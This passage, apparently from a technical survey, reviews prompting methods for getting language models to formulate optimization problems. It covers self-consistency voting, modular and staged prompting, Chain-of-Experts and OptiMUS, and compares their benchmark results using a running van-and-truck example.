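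The table shows results on the corrected NL4Opt with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. All three methods had the grammar in the prompt.

| Method | Correct | Compile errors | Runtime errors | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 30.3% | 49.0% | 17.2% | 3.3% |
| Chain-of-thought | 46.7% | 1.9% | 46.2% | 5.1% |
| SyntAGM | 77.1% | 0.9% | 13.0% | 8.9% |

SyntAGM had the most correct answers and also the most wrong ones, because far more of its models produced an answer. About 10% of the answers from each of the three methods were wrong, so an answer from SyntAGM was no more trustworthy than one from the standard prompt. The checks and repairs seem to have helped mainly by getting more models to run.

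Detailed error messages clearly improved accuracy. On 80 harder problems, GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.2% when the compiler returned only "Syntax error", 53.7% when it added the line number, and 60.0% when it also explained the error and how to fix it. Explanatory comments in the models made them easier to read but didn't change accuracy.

The checks can miss errors, as one of the paper's examples shows. The task is to schedule the landings of three aircraft, with a penalty for each one that lands before or after its target time. GPT-4.1 wrote a model that compiled, passed the language model's review and gave the reference value of 0, but didn't fully match the description. In another run, with GPT-5, the reviewing model flagged a formulation with one runway and a fixed landing order, because the description requires an appropriate runway for each aircraft.

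The value of 0 was weak evidence in any case. The target times are 4, 8 and 14, and the longest required separation between any two landings is 4, so all three aircraft can land exactly on time. Penalties can't be negative, so 0 is the lowest possible total penalty. A model without separation constraints would also return 0.

### Code at once or after a written formulation

In *CAFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2024) argued for translating the problem description directly into code. They used one compact prompt to generate a program, then cleaned it up automatically and ran it. On NL4Opt, this improved accuracy across several models without requiring a longer process.

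The advantage doesn't hold on every benchmark. In the 2025 survey results that Zhu and colleagues reproduce, CAFA scores 6.9 points higher than the standard prompt on the corrected NL4Opt and slightly higher on IndustryOR and Mamo Easy LP, but 13.2 points lower on Mamo Complex LP and 23.6 points lower on NLP4LP.

Zhu and colleagues tested the opposite approach on their 153 problems. GPT-4o fills in a structured form with the sets, data, variables, objective and constraints instead of writing a program, and ordinary software turns the form into a Gurobi model. The researchers added the parts of the method one at a time.

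| Version | Correct | Undefined-name failures |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Gurobi code | 7.2% | not reported |
| Structured formulation | 35.9% | 81 |
| Each constraint written out separately | 57.5% | 41 |
| Automatic corrections | 68.6% | 29 |

The instruction to write out each constraint addresses a common cause of undefined names. A rule such as "every shop receives its order" stands for many constraints, and a model usually writes it once with an index i for the shop. If the code doesn't define which shops i covers, the program stops. Writing one constraint per shop avoids the index but makes the output much longer on large problems. The automatic corrections mostly standardize names and data, though a few change variable types or the direction of a constraint.

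The 7.2% for direct code is misleadingly low. Zhu and colleagues didn't tune that prompt. It was meant for translating a finished formulation and contained the word "null" where the formulation should have been. The survey's standard prompt, also on GPT-4o, solved about 52% of the same problems. Compared with the standard prompt, the full method gains roughly 16 points instead of 61, and the structured formulation without the later additions does worse. The two studies used different procedures, so the 16 points are approximate.

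The experiment on Qwen2.5-7B described earlier is a cleaner comparison. Writing more before the code helped on Mamo Complex LP but not on Mamo Easy LP, so direct code seems adequate for short problems, while longer ones benefit from a formulation first, at least with models of that size. We can't tell from either experiment whether the strongest current models still need the extra step.

A written formulation is also easier to check. The firm's dispatcher could notice that the truck limit is missing from a list of constraints, but might not notice this in a page of Python. The check is only useful if the code matches the formulation, and the two can differ when a language model writes both. Software like that of Zhu and colleagues avoids this problem because it always turns the same formulation into the same solver model.

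## Self-consistency: drawing several formulations and choosing among them

The prompts described so far produce one formulation, which may be wrong. Self-consistency produces several and selects the most common result. If five runs of the same prompt on the van-and-truck example lead to costs of 560, 535, 560, 580 and 560, the method returns 560.

### Sampling and counting

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the method as an addition to chain-of-thought prompting. It has three steps:

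1. Send the same prompt to the model K times, at a temperature above zero.
2. Extract the final answer from each reply.
3. Return the most frequent answer.

In symbols, with aᵢ as the answer in reply i:

chosen answer = argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

The term 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 if reply i gives the answer a and 0 if it doesn't, so the sum counts the votes for a. Two replies that reach 560 by different reasoning both count as votes for 560, because only the answers are compared.

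The temperature has to be high enough for the replies to differ, or the vote adds little. Wang and colleagues mostly used 0.7, with 40 samples per question. This raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a Google model, from 56.5% with a single chain of thought to 74.4% on GSM8K, and from 35.8% to 48.3% on AQuA. They suggested starting with 5 or 10 samples, which bring most of the gain.

These models are long out of date, but one follow-up test is still useful. With another Google model, LaMDA, the researchers shuffled the worked examples in the prompt 40 times and took the model's most likely reply to each version. Voting over those replies raised accuracy on GSM8K from 17.1% to 19.2%, while voting over 40 random samples from one prompt raised it to 27.7%.

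### When a vote makes the answer worse

Suppose each sample is right with probability p, and all the wrong samples give the same wrong answer. A vote among three independent samples is right if at least two of them are:

P(vote is right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each sample is independently correct with probability p = 0.70, a majority vote over three samples is correct with probability 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784, so the vote helps. For p = 0.40, the probability is 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352, which is worse than a single sample. With five samples, the two results are further apart, at 0.837 and 0.317.

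The result changes if the wrong answers all differ. With p = 0.40, there is a 0.432 chance that exactly one of the three samples is right. Each answer then has one vote, and a random choice among them is right a third of the time. This adds 0.144 to the chance of choosing the right answer, bringing it to 0.496. Voting now helps a model that is usually wrong, because the wrong answers cannot form a majority. As the number of samples grows, the vote settles on the model's most likely answer, so the right answer needs to be more likely than any single wrong one.

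The probability p is specific to each problem. Voting would help on every problem if a model that scores 70% on a benchmark had a 70% chance of solving each one. It would change nothing if the model always solved the same 70% of the problems and always failed the rest in the same way. Real models fall between these two cases. If the phrase "only 2 trucks" leads a model to write t = 2 in six replies out of ten, a vote over many samples will return 580 almost every time.

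*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) compares a vote over 64 samples with a single sample on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the questions that improved gained more than the others lost. Even on the questions where Qwen's samples agreed most, the winning answer was right only 52.5% of the time.

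Wrong answers can easily match when a question has only four options. An optimal cost can be almost any number, so formulations with careless mistakes are less likely to produce the same value, but formulations that share a misreading of the problem still will.

### What to count when the answer is a formulation

Voting requires a program to recognize when two answers are the same, but two correct formulations may have different variables. In the SAGE study, Zhao and colleagues drew 16 answers per problem from their model and found an average of 2.3 distinct types of decision variable among the correct ones, so a vote on the text would split the correct answers.

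Most studies therefore solve each formulation and vote on the optimal value. In the van-and-truck example, voting rejects the version that allows fractions, as long as most samples give 560. It can't distinguish the correct formulation from the one without the truck limit, because both give 560. If the program returns the first formulation with the winning value, the firm may get the faulty one. Li and Hai's deletion tests suggest that formulations missing a constraint often have the same optimal value as the correct one.

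A vote on two sets of data would be more selective:

| Formulation | Optimum, truck at 200 | Optimum, truck at 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 560 | 480 |
| No truck limit | 560 | 450 |
| Exactly 2 trucks | 580 | 480 |
| Fractions allowed | 535 | 435 |

At either price alone, the correct formulation has the same optimum as a faulty one, but the pair of values is different in every row. This check requires an abstract formulation, or at least code whose numbers a program can replace.

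Some problems have no objective value to vote on. In *DCP-Bench-Open* (Michailidis, Tsouros and Guns, 2025), 110 of the 164 problems ask only for an arrangement that satisfies all the rules, as a Sudoku does. The researchers vote on the solution itself, which in our example would be the numbers of vans and trucks. That can split the votes of correct formulations when several plans are equally good. If a truck cost 180, the firm could pay 540 for either 1 truck and 4 vans or 2 trucks and 2 vans, and the solver might return either.

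A vote can also take the structure of the formulation into account. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Solver-Informed RL*, give each candidate a score with four parts:

score = √(same optimal value) + √(same direction) + √(same number of yes-or-no variables) + √(same number of other whole-number variables)

Each term counts the candidates that share the feature, including the one being scored, and "direction" means minimizing or maximizing. Suppose two candidates give 560, two allow fractions and give 535, and one requires exactly 2 trucks and gives 580. A vote on values ties 560 with 535. All five candidates minimize and have no yes-or-no variables, so those terms add the same amount to every score. The three candidates that give 560 or 580 each have two whole-number variables, while the two that give 535 have none. The scores are 7.62 for 560, 7.30 for 535 and 7.20 for 580, so the correct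 answer, 560, wins.

This score still can't detect the missing truck limit, since it ignores constraints. *StarOR* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2026) includes the number of constraints in a similar check. Counting constraints would separate the two formulations that give 560, unless the correct one sets the truck limit when it creates the variable, as Gurobi allows. In that case, only the box constraint is counted in each formulation.

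A graph-based equivalence test such as ORGEval's could also group the candidates, but it is so strict that it would put many correct formulations in separate groups and split their votes.

The remaining option is to have a language model choose. *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, 2023) has the model read all the replies together and pick the one most consistent with the rest. With eight replies from PaLM 2-L, this method scored 90.2% on GSM8K, against 90.4% for an ordinary vote. On a set of database queries, GPT-3.5 scored 45.5% with this method and 45.6% with a vote on the results of running the code. Accuracy on GSM8K fell when the model had to compare 16 replies, possibly because it was bad at counting or at handling so much text.

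Such a judge could reject a formulation for lacking a truck limit that the other four contain, which a vote on values can't do. It could also choose a formulation for its common layout over one with the correct constraint. The 2023 experiments did not include optimization problems.

### Results on optimization problems

Chen, Xia and colleagues compared votes over 5 and 10 candidates from Qwen2.5-7B. They gave the model a different role for each candidate, so the variety came from the prompts as well as random sampling. The averages below also include Mamo Complex LP.

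| Method | NL4Opt | Mamo Easy LP | IndustryOR | OptMATH | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 65.7% | 81.9% | 19.0% | 4.1% | 37.6% |
| Values, 5 candidates | 69.8% | 85.3% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 42.2% |
| Values, 10 candidates | 68.6% | 85.6% | 28.0% | 9.8% | 44.4% |
| Values and structure, 5 | 70.6% | 85.4% | 26.0% | 13.0% | 45.0% |
| Values and structure, 10 | 69.0% | 85.7% | 30.0% | 16.6% | 46.3% |

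The structural vote over 5 candidates did slightly better than the vote on values over 10, and used about half the compute for generation. Nearly all of its advantage came from the harder sets, where the right value is less likely to win a vote on values alone.

Using several roles may have helped too. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) kept the number of samples fixed on mathematics problems and varied how many solution approaches they covered. With eight samples, going from one approach to four raised the vote's accuracy by 5 to 11 percentage points. Nobody seems to have tested varying the approach on formulations, but in the van-and-truck example, some prompts could ask for the number of trucks as a variable and others for a yes-or-no variable for each truck.

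The StarOR study has the most detailed figures on how much computation voting takes. Li and colleagues chose among programs from Qwen3-4B-Instruct by voting on their optimal values. This small model solved 10.8% of the OptMATH problems in one attempt. The row for 60 samples comes from a separate comparison.

| Samples | Correct | Tokens per problem | Seconds per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5% | 8,600 | 37 |
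| 4 | 15.9% | 17,400 | 46 |
| 8 | 20.3% | 36,100 | 63 |
| 16 | 21.9% | 71,300 | 82 |
| 32 | 24.9% | 141,800 | 104 |
| 60 | 30.7% | 265,000 | 120 |

Each doubling from 2 to 32 samples added about 3 percentage points and doubled the number of tokens. Time rose more slowly because the computer generated and ran the candidates in parallel.

With two candidates, voting can't settle a disagreement, so any gain in the first row must come from discarding programs that don't run. This filtering also contributes to the gains in the other rows, and the figures don't show how much of the improvement comes from agreement among candidates.

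In Michailidis and colleagues' tests, voting over 10 samples raised accuracy by more than 10 percentage points for each of five models, including GPT-5.1. But 19 of GPT-5.1's 164 single attempts had failed visibly, for instance with a crash or a timeout, and replacing those with programs that ran could explain much of its gain. When GPT-5.1 then checked and repaired the winning program up to ten times, its accuracy reached 90.2%, compared with 70.1% for a single attempt. GPT-5.1 has no temperature setting, so its samples differed only through the model's own randomness.

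Those scores use only the data in the prompt. For 23 of the problems, the researchers also had hidden data sets. A single attempt by GPT-5.1 solved 78.3% of these problems with the prompt's data, but only 60.9% with every data set. Sampling and checking didn't remove the gap. Some of the selected programs still worked on the prompt's data but failed on all the hidden sets, an error that a vote on the prompt's data can't detect.

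### How much better selection could do

Voting can return the right answer only if that answer is common among the samples. *SAGE* shows how many problems could be solved by a selector that always recognized a correct formulation. Zhao and colleagues' model solved 45.8% of the OptMATH problems in one attempt, but at least one of 16 attempts was right on 71%. On IndustryOR the figures were 69.0% and 86%, and on ComplexOR 61.1% and 72%. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) explains that voting doesn't close such gaps because a rare correct sample doesn't change which answer is most common.

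A judge may not find those rare samples either. Li and colleagues used the same small model to score all 60 of its candidates on OptMATH, relying on agreement only to break ties. This gave 28.5%, slightly less than the 30.7% from the vote.

Search methods select earlier, while the formulation is still incomplete. Autoformulation, a 2024 method by Astorga and colleagues, builds a tree of partial formulations, uses a language model to rank them, and removes equivalent ones. In the StarOR tests with the small Qwen model, it averaged 45.2% on five benchmarks, compared with 37.5% for a single attempt and 48.5% for a plain vote over 16 complete programs. The search therefore added less than the vote, although the comparison comes from researchers with a competing method.

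StarOR also searches, but it completes each partial formulation, runs the code, and uses the results to decide where to search next. This search averaged 60.8%. The full method also temporarily adjusts the model's weights for each problem, rewarding the better candidates.

When Li and colleagues rewarded candidates only for agreeing with the majority, average accuracy stayed at 60.8%. Accuracy rose by 2.4 points on Mamo Easy LP and 1.2 on NL4Opt, and fell by about 1 point on Mamo Complex LP and IndustryOR and 1.8 on OptMATH. The changes are small but in the expected direction, since rewarding agreement helps on problems the model usually gets right and hurts on those it usually gets wrong. When the reward also depended on structure, extra test cases and whether the code ran, the average rose to 65.0%.

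### Reasoning models and the cost of more samples

A reasoning model already uses many tokens on one answer, so it matters whether sampling several answers still helps. Althoubi (2026) tested this in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* with two sizes of Qwen3, which can run with its reasoning mode on or off. Both modes use the same weights, so training can't explain any difference between them.

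On five mathematics and science benchmarks, Althoubi drew eight answers per question and calculated how often two wrong answers to the same question matched. Reasoning raised this rate in all ten comparisons. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51. When the model is wrong with reasoning on, it is more likely to repeat the same wrong answer, which makes it harder for a vote to correct the error.

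However, reasoning also makes the model wrong less often. It cut the share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right from 36.9% to 13.6%. Across a wider group of models on MATH-500, going from one sample to eight added 3.5 percentage points to accuracy without reasoning and 1.1 with it, in both cases about a quarter of the remaining errors. Althoubi also tried seven methods of giving more weight to answers in which the model seemed more confident, but none reliably beat the plain vote.

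Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, found a similar ceiling. On MATH-500, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 98% with one sample to 99.2% with 3 and 99.6% with 15, using about 15 times the tokens. Loo considers this wasteful, and for most uses it is, though the extra samples cut the error rate by four-fifths. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite became slightly less accurate beyond 15 samples. A second model chose the final answer, so the decline may come from that step rather than from the samples. In *Batch-of-Thought* (2026), voting over only three samples lowered accuracy on GPQA by 2.5 points, at about three times the cost.

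Models score lower on optimization benchmarks than on MATH-500, so there are more errors for a vote to correct. Token use varies widely by model. At the median output lengths from the tests of direct prompting, ten samples would take about 7,500 tokens from Claude Opus 4.6 and 113,000 from DeepSeek-V4 Flash.

Stopping early reduces the number of samples needed. If the limit is ten samples and the first six agree, the other four can't change the result. *Best-of-∞* (2025) stops even sooner, once the majority is clear at a chosen level of confidence. Loo cites an earlier method of this kind that used up to 7.9 times fewer samples and lost less than 0.1% in accuracy. The savings are largest on easy problems, where the samples agree early, but samples that share an error can also agree early.

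### Three drafts in a single reply

Some prompts use the name "self-consistency" for a different procedure:

```
Draft three formulations of this problem internally. Compare them and
output only the one that is most consistent with the others.
```

This prompt asks for one reply, so the drafts are not independent samples. The model writes the second draft with the first already in its input, and if the first gives t = 2, the others may well repeat it. If the later drafts always copied the first, a model that is right 70% of the time would stay at 70% instead of rising to 78.4%, the accuracy of a majority vote over three independent samples. A model without a separate reasoning mode may also write no drafts at all, as with other prompts that ask for hidden reasoning.

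Also, no program extracts the three answers, solves the formulations, or compares their optimal values to count how many agree. The model just outputs a choice, so the user can't tell whether the drafts agreed.

The instruction may still improve the formulation, because comparing drafts can lead the model to recheck the problem and find a missing constraint. It also takes much less computation than three full samples. But any improvement would come from reviewing the work, which is closer to chain-of-thought than to voting, so the results for sampled votes don't apply to this kind of prompt. To get an actual vote, the user has to send the prompt several times in separate conversations, run each program and count the results.

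## Modular prompting: building the formulation in stages

In modular prompting, the model writes a single formulation one part at a time, rather than the whole formulation several times as in self-consistency. Each prompt includes the answers to the earlier ones, so the model can build on them.

Most systems that work this way also give each stage a role, make extra calls to the model, and run the code to look for errors. Any of these additions could improve the formulation, so a good score for the whole system doesn't show that the stages helped.

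### Least-to-most and decomposed prompting

The idea predates its use in optimization. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for problems harder than the worked examples in the prompt, on which chain-of-thought often failed. The model first breaks a question into simpler ones, then answers them in order, and each new prompt includes the answers so far.

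One test was to join the last letters of a list of words, so that "thinking, machine" gives "ge". The examples in the prompt had two and three words. With least-to-most prompting, the model extended its previous result by one word at a time. On lists of 12 words it was right 74.0% of the time, compared with 31.8% for chain-of-thought. On SCAN, where the model has to turn commands such as "look thrice after jump" into sequences of actions, Codex was right 99.7% of the time with least-to-most prompting, compared with 16.2% for chain-of-thought.

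In most of the remaining errors on the word lists, the model dropped or repeated a letter while joining the pieces. Very few errors came from choosing a wrong letter. Formulations built in parts can also go wrong when the parts are combined.

Decomposed prompting, from the same year, uses a library of prompts that each handle one kind of subproblem, as *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) explains. Modular prompting for optimization combines the two ideas by using a specialized prompt for each part of the formulation and passing the answers to later prompts. The designer can usually choose the stages in advance, because every formulation has variables, an objective and constraints.

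### The van-and-truck example in four stages

In this version, every prompt includes the problem description and the output of the earlier stages.

| Stage | Instruction | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | List the quantities the firm can choose. Give the unit and type of each. | v = vans hired, t = trucks hired, both whole numbers, 0 or more |
| Objective | Using these variables, write the quantity to minimize or maximize. | minimize 90v + 200t |
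| Constraints | Using these variables, write one inequality for each rule in the text. | 40v + 100t ≥ 260, t ≤ 2 |
| Assembly | Combine the parts. Report any symbol that has no definition. | the full formulation |

The third prompt has only one task, to find the rules, so the model should be less likely to overlook the truck limit. A person or a program can also check each output before the next stage uses it.

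A simpler variant lists all four steps in one prompt, and Refai and Ahmed scored such a prompt alongside the other five styles. The model writes everything in one reply, so the variables can't be checked before it writes the objective. This makes the variant closer to chain-of-thought with named steps.

### How an early error spreads

Suppose the first stage defines t as the number of boxes sent by truck instead of the number of trucks. The second stage converts the truck cost of 200 per 100 boxes to 2 per box and writes the objective as 90v + 2t. The third stage writes 40v + t ≥ 260 for the boxes and t ≤ 200 for the capacity of two trucks. All the symbols have definitions, so the assembly stage reports no problems.

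The solver returns 2 vans and 180 boxes by truck, at a cost of 540. But 180 boxes need two trucks, and the firm has to pay for both in full, so the plan costs 580, which is 20 more than the best plan. The output of both later stages was reasonable given the variable they received. The formulation is wrong because no variable counts the trucks, and the price of 2 per box holds only when trucks are full.

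To repair this, a later stage would have to add a variable for the number of trucks, which the instruction "using these variables" discourages. With a single prompt, the model is freer to revise its definitions, although it may still keep the ones it has already written.

If a formulation needs three stages, and each is right with probability p when the earlier ones are right, then

P(formulation is right) = p³

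If each stage is independently right 90% of the time, three stages produce a correct formulation only 73% of the time, and five stages only 59%.

A single prompt also has to get every part right, so this multiplication alone isn't an argument against stages. Stages help if they make the parts more reliable. If a basic prompt solves 80% of problems, each of three stages has to be right 92.8% of the time to match it. Checks between the stages can raise them to that rate. A check that fixes half the errors and doesn't change correct work would raise p from 0.9 to 0.95, and the overall success rate from 73% to 86%.

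### Dividing the work by role, by clause and by topic

Chain-of-Experts, the system that Xiao and colleagues presented in 2024, divides the work among roles. The paper counts 11 experts, though its appendix lists 12. They include a terminology interpreter, a modelling expert, a programmer and a code reviewer. Each is a language model with its own prompt, and some can consult reference material such as the Gurobi manual. The system works as follows:

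1. A conductor, also a language model, reads the problem and chooses an expert.
2. The expert adds a comment to a shared record, which the conductor and later experts can read.
3. After five such steps, a reducer combines the comments into an answer with a program.
4. An evaluator runs the program. If it fails, the system goes back through the experts, starting with the most recent, and asks each one to review its work.
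5. When an expert finds its own mistake, the conductor starts a new round, up to a total of three.

Xiao and colleagues call the fourth step backward reflection. Suppose the modelling expert misreads "only 2 trucks" as two vehicles in total, and the solver finds no possible plan. The programmer first confirms that the code matches the formulation. The modelling expert then rereads the problem and corrects the constraint.

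The table shows results with GPT-3.5. LPWP is another name for the NL4Opt problems. In Solo Performance, one model plays several characters, and in Reflexion, one model runs its program and revises it.

| Method | LPWP | ComplexOR |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 42.4% | 0.5% |
| Chain-of-thought | 45.8% | 0.5% |
| Solo Performance | 46.8% | 7.0% |
| Reflexion | 50.7% | 13.5% |
| Chain-of-Experts | 58.9% | 25.9% |

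On ComplexOR, a score of 0.5% means one success in 185 attempts (37 problems, five runs each). Chain-of-Experts solved 10 of the 37 problems in its best run. With GPT-4, it scored 64.2% on LPWP and 31.4% on ComplexOR, while the standard prompt scored 47.3% and 4.9%.

OptiMUS (AhmadiTeshnizi, Gao and colleagues, *OptiMUS-0.3*, 2024) divides the problem itself into "clauses", each of which is an objective or a single constraint. The system first replaces the numbers in the text with symbols and describes every clause in ordinary language. It then formulates the clauses one at a time, adding variables as needed, and writes code for each. Finally, it joins the pieces of code and runs the program. If the program fails, the error message goes to a language model, which has up to five attempts to repair the code.

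A connection graph records which variables appear in which clauses. For the van-and-truck example it has five nodes: v, t, the cost, the box constraint and the truck limit. Both variables are linked to the cost and the box constraint, but only t is linked to the truck limit. So when the model writes the code for the truck limit, it receives t, the number of trucks available and a short background note, but nothing about van capacity. This saves little in such a small example, but it keeps each prompt short in a problem with hundreds of constraints.

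OptiMUS also checks its own work with specific questions, such as whether both sides of a constraint have the same units. If t counts boxes, this check should catch t ≤ 2, which compares boxes with trucks. It wouldn't catch t ≤ 200 in the example above, because both sides are in boxes.

In one test, the check on extracted constraints changed 41 of 50 wrong constraints and only 7 of 226 right ones. The check on their mathematical form changed 22 of 26 wrong forms and 2 of 233 right ones. Changing a wrong constraint doesn't always correct it, but checks this selective can offset much of the accuracy lost as errors accumulate across stages.

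The next table shows results on NLP4LP, where an answer had to match both the optimal value and the plan.

| Method | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 47.3% | 33.2% |
| Reflexion | 53.0% | 42.6% |
| Chain-of-Experts | 64.2% | 49.2% |
| OptiMUS-0.3 | 86.6% | 73.7% |

AhmadiTeshnizi and colleagues say they used GPT-4o for every method, but their first three scores on easy problems are identical to those Xiao and colleagues reported for GPT-4 on LPWP. If those scores were taken from that paper, the "easy" column compares different models on different problems, and OptiMUS's lead there means little. The scores on hard problems don't have this overlap.

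The third approach groups related constraints. *Guiding Large Language Models in Modeling Optimization Problems via Question Partitioning* (Pan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes PaMOP, a system that works this way. A language model first lists the constraints and variables and summarizes the problem. Ordinary software then arranges the constraints in a tree, separating groups that share no variables and splitting those further by how close together the constraints are in the text and how similar their wording is. The language model formulates each small group using the summary as context, and the system merges the results and adds the objective last.

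One example is a seaport that unloads containers from trains, stores them in a yard and loads them onto ships. The partition puts the move from train to yard in one part and the move from yard to ship in another. With a single prompt, the language model omitted the requirement to meet the ships' demand. The solver then found a plan costing 15,000, the cost of unloading 200 containers in the first month and none afterwards. The correct optimum is 251,500.

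PaMOP also checks constraints by translating them back into words. One model explains what a constraint does without seeing the original description, and another compares the explanation with that description. This could catch errors such as a truck capacity wrongly set to 110, or t = 2 in place of t ≤ 2, even if the program runs. It would not catch a rule that the first step failed to list, because there would be no constraint to translate.

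PaMOP solved all six industrial problems that Pan and colleagues chose themselves, while OptiMUS solved three and Reflexion solved one. The six included a storage problem with 124 variables and 162 constraints.

### Newer tests

In *COOPA*, Li and colleagues compared their own system with four earlier ones on eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. The test problems came from Mamo Complex LP, IndustryOR and BWOR.

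COOPA first extracts the parameters, variables, objective and constraints, and attaches a quotation from the problem text to each item. A language model then scores the four parts from 0 to 100 and explains the scores. The system repeats both steps twice, each time with the earlier attempts and scores in the prompt, and keeps the formulation whose weakest part has the highest score. Another stage chooses a solver.

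One problem assigns five workers to the five stations of an assembly line, where the slowest station limits the output. The first formulation maximized the sum of the workers' speeds, which came to 28. The scoring step gave this objective 30 out of 100 and the other parts at least 95. The second attempt introduced a variable for the speed of the slowest station, and the final answer, 5 pieces per minute, was correct. The quotations alone wouldn't have exposed the error, because the sentence quoted for the first objective was the relevant one.

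The accuracy figures below are averages over the eight models. Li and colleagues measured the cost separately, on 30 problems with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| System | Accuracy | Model calls per problem | Tokens per problem | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COOPA | 64.8% | 14.5 | 146,000 | $0.138 |
| OR-LLM-Agent | 61.6% | 2.1 | 9,800 | $0.020 |
| OptiTree | 61.3% | 3.5 | 15,600 | $0.028 |
| Chain-of-Experts | 60.1% | 7.0 | 26,000 | $0.044 |
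| OptiMUS | 35.4% | 36.4 | 88,700 | $0.103 |

OR-LLM-Agent has just three stages: mathematics, code and debugging. COOPA scored 3.2 points higher but used about 15 times as many tokens. The table shows little gain from elaborate staging, though a firm might accept an extra 12 cents for a formulation it will use every night. The table also has no row for a single prompt, so it can't show whether the simplest system does better than one.

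OptiMUS scored 48.7% with GPT-4.1 but 17.7% with the stronger GPT-5.2. A stronger model should not make a method so much worse, so the low average may be due to software or prompts that don't suit newer models.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Language Models as Optimization Modeling Agents*, did include a single prompt, called direct generation, in which the model writes one program and the computer runs it once. They tested 11 Qwen models, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, on 2,634 problems from nine benchmarks. Their alternative, OptiCycle, uses the same model throughout instead of separate experts. The model writes code, sees the output or error message, and revises the code, for up to ten turns. The Python session stays open between turns, so the model can change one constraint without rebuilding everything.

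A second version, OptiState, adds a formulation stage. Before writing code, the model lists the sets, parameters, variables, objective and constraints in a file. It can edit this file later to correct an early mistake, such as the wrong definition of t.

On two of the models, the researchers also ran six earlier methods. Five have several steps, while CAFA is a single prompt.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
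|---|---|---|
| Direct generation | 50.3% | 46.5% |
| CAFA | 54.2% | 51.0% |
| Chain-of-Experts | 43.5% | 51.4% |
| ORMind | 52.1% | 50.0% |
| AutoFormulation | 50.1% | 52.6% |
| OptiMUS | 52.6% | 60.7% |
| Reflexion | 49.1% | 60.9% |
| OptiCycle | 62.7% | 65.2% |
| OptiState | 64.2% | 67.5% |

On Qwen3-4B, none of the multi-step methods beat CAFA's single prompt, and two did worse than direct generation, with a third about level.

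The comparison favours OptiCycle in one respect, because it could revise its code many times, while Reflexion had one revision and ORMind one repair. The test also used a much shorter version of Chain-of-Experts than the original, with three experts and a reducer. But OptiCycle didn't win by using more computation overall, since on Qwen3.5-9B it used 11,800 tokens per problem, compared with 14,500 for Reflexion and 31,600 for OptiMUS.

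OptiCycle's largest gain over direct generation was 49.5 points, on Qwen3-14B, which rose from 17.5% to 67.0%. The smaller Qwen3-8B scored 58.0% with direct generation. The larger model is unlikely to be so much worse at modelling, so its direct programs probably failed for technical reasons that a second attempt could fix. For the four models that already scored above 50%, OptiCycle added between 6.0 and 12.5 points. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, solved almost nothing under any method.

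### Separating the effects

Each row of the next table compares two versions of a system on the same model or models. The second column shows what the fuller version adds.

| Test | Addition | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaMOP, NLP4LP | Partition into stages | 25.3% | 48.5% |
| OptiState and OptiCycle, Qwen3.5-9B | Written formulation before the code | 65.2% | 67.5% |
| Chain-of-Experts, ComplexOR | Roles and reference material | 18.8% | 25.9% |
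| COOPA, eight models | Two more attempts, with scoring | 61.8% | 64.8% |
| Chain-of-Experts, ComplexOR | Backward reflection | 22.7% | 25.9% |
| OptiMUS-0.3, hard problems | Debugging after a run | 26.7% | 73.7% |
| OptiCycle and direct generation, Qwen3.5-9B | Running and revising, without stages | 46.5% | 65.2% |

The PaMOP result is the best evidence for staging, since the 23-point gain came before the system made any corrections. The partition seems to have improved the formulations as well as the code, because the share of running programs with the right answer rose from 52% to 76%. Adding corrections raised overall accuracy to 62.3%, mainly because more programs ran. But the partition requires more calls to the model, and Pan and colleagues didn't test what the same number of calls would achieve without it. Their model, GPT-4, is also old.

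OptiState, a more recent test, compares versions with and without the formulation stage and keeps the run-and-revise loop in both. The stage raised the scores of five of the 11 Qwen models, lowered those of five others and made no difference to the smallest. The largest loss was 1.8 points, and the largest gain was 19.6 points, on Qwen3.5-4B. Accuracy fell by 0.1 points on Qwen3.6-27B, the newest model in the study. On Qwen3.5-9B, the stage raised accuracy on Mamo Complex LP from 31.9% to 38.4% but lowered it on Mamo Easy LP from 89.0% to 86.7%. It also increased that model's token use by 84%.

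The debugging result shows that dividing the work into stages can introduce errors. Without debugging, OptiMUS solved 26.7% of the hard problems, fewer than the standard prompt's 33.2%. AhmadiTeshnizi and colleagues explain that separately written pieces of code can be inconsistent in details such as variable names, which debugging fixes. Part of the 47-point gain from debugging therefore comes from correcting errors that the division introduced. The study didn't test OptiMUS without the stages or without the connection graph, so it doesn't measure what either contributes.

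Chain-of-Experts gives some evidence about how finely to divide the formulation into stages. On LPWP, the conductor called the programmer on 99% of problems and the modelling expert on 88%, but the separate experts for variables, constraints and the objective on only 10% to 14%. Even with GPT-3.5 as the conductor, one expert usually wrote the whole formulation. Xiao and colleagues suggest that language models can understand a problem statement directly and no longer need to extract its elements one by one.

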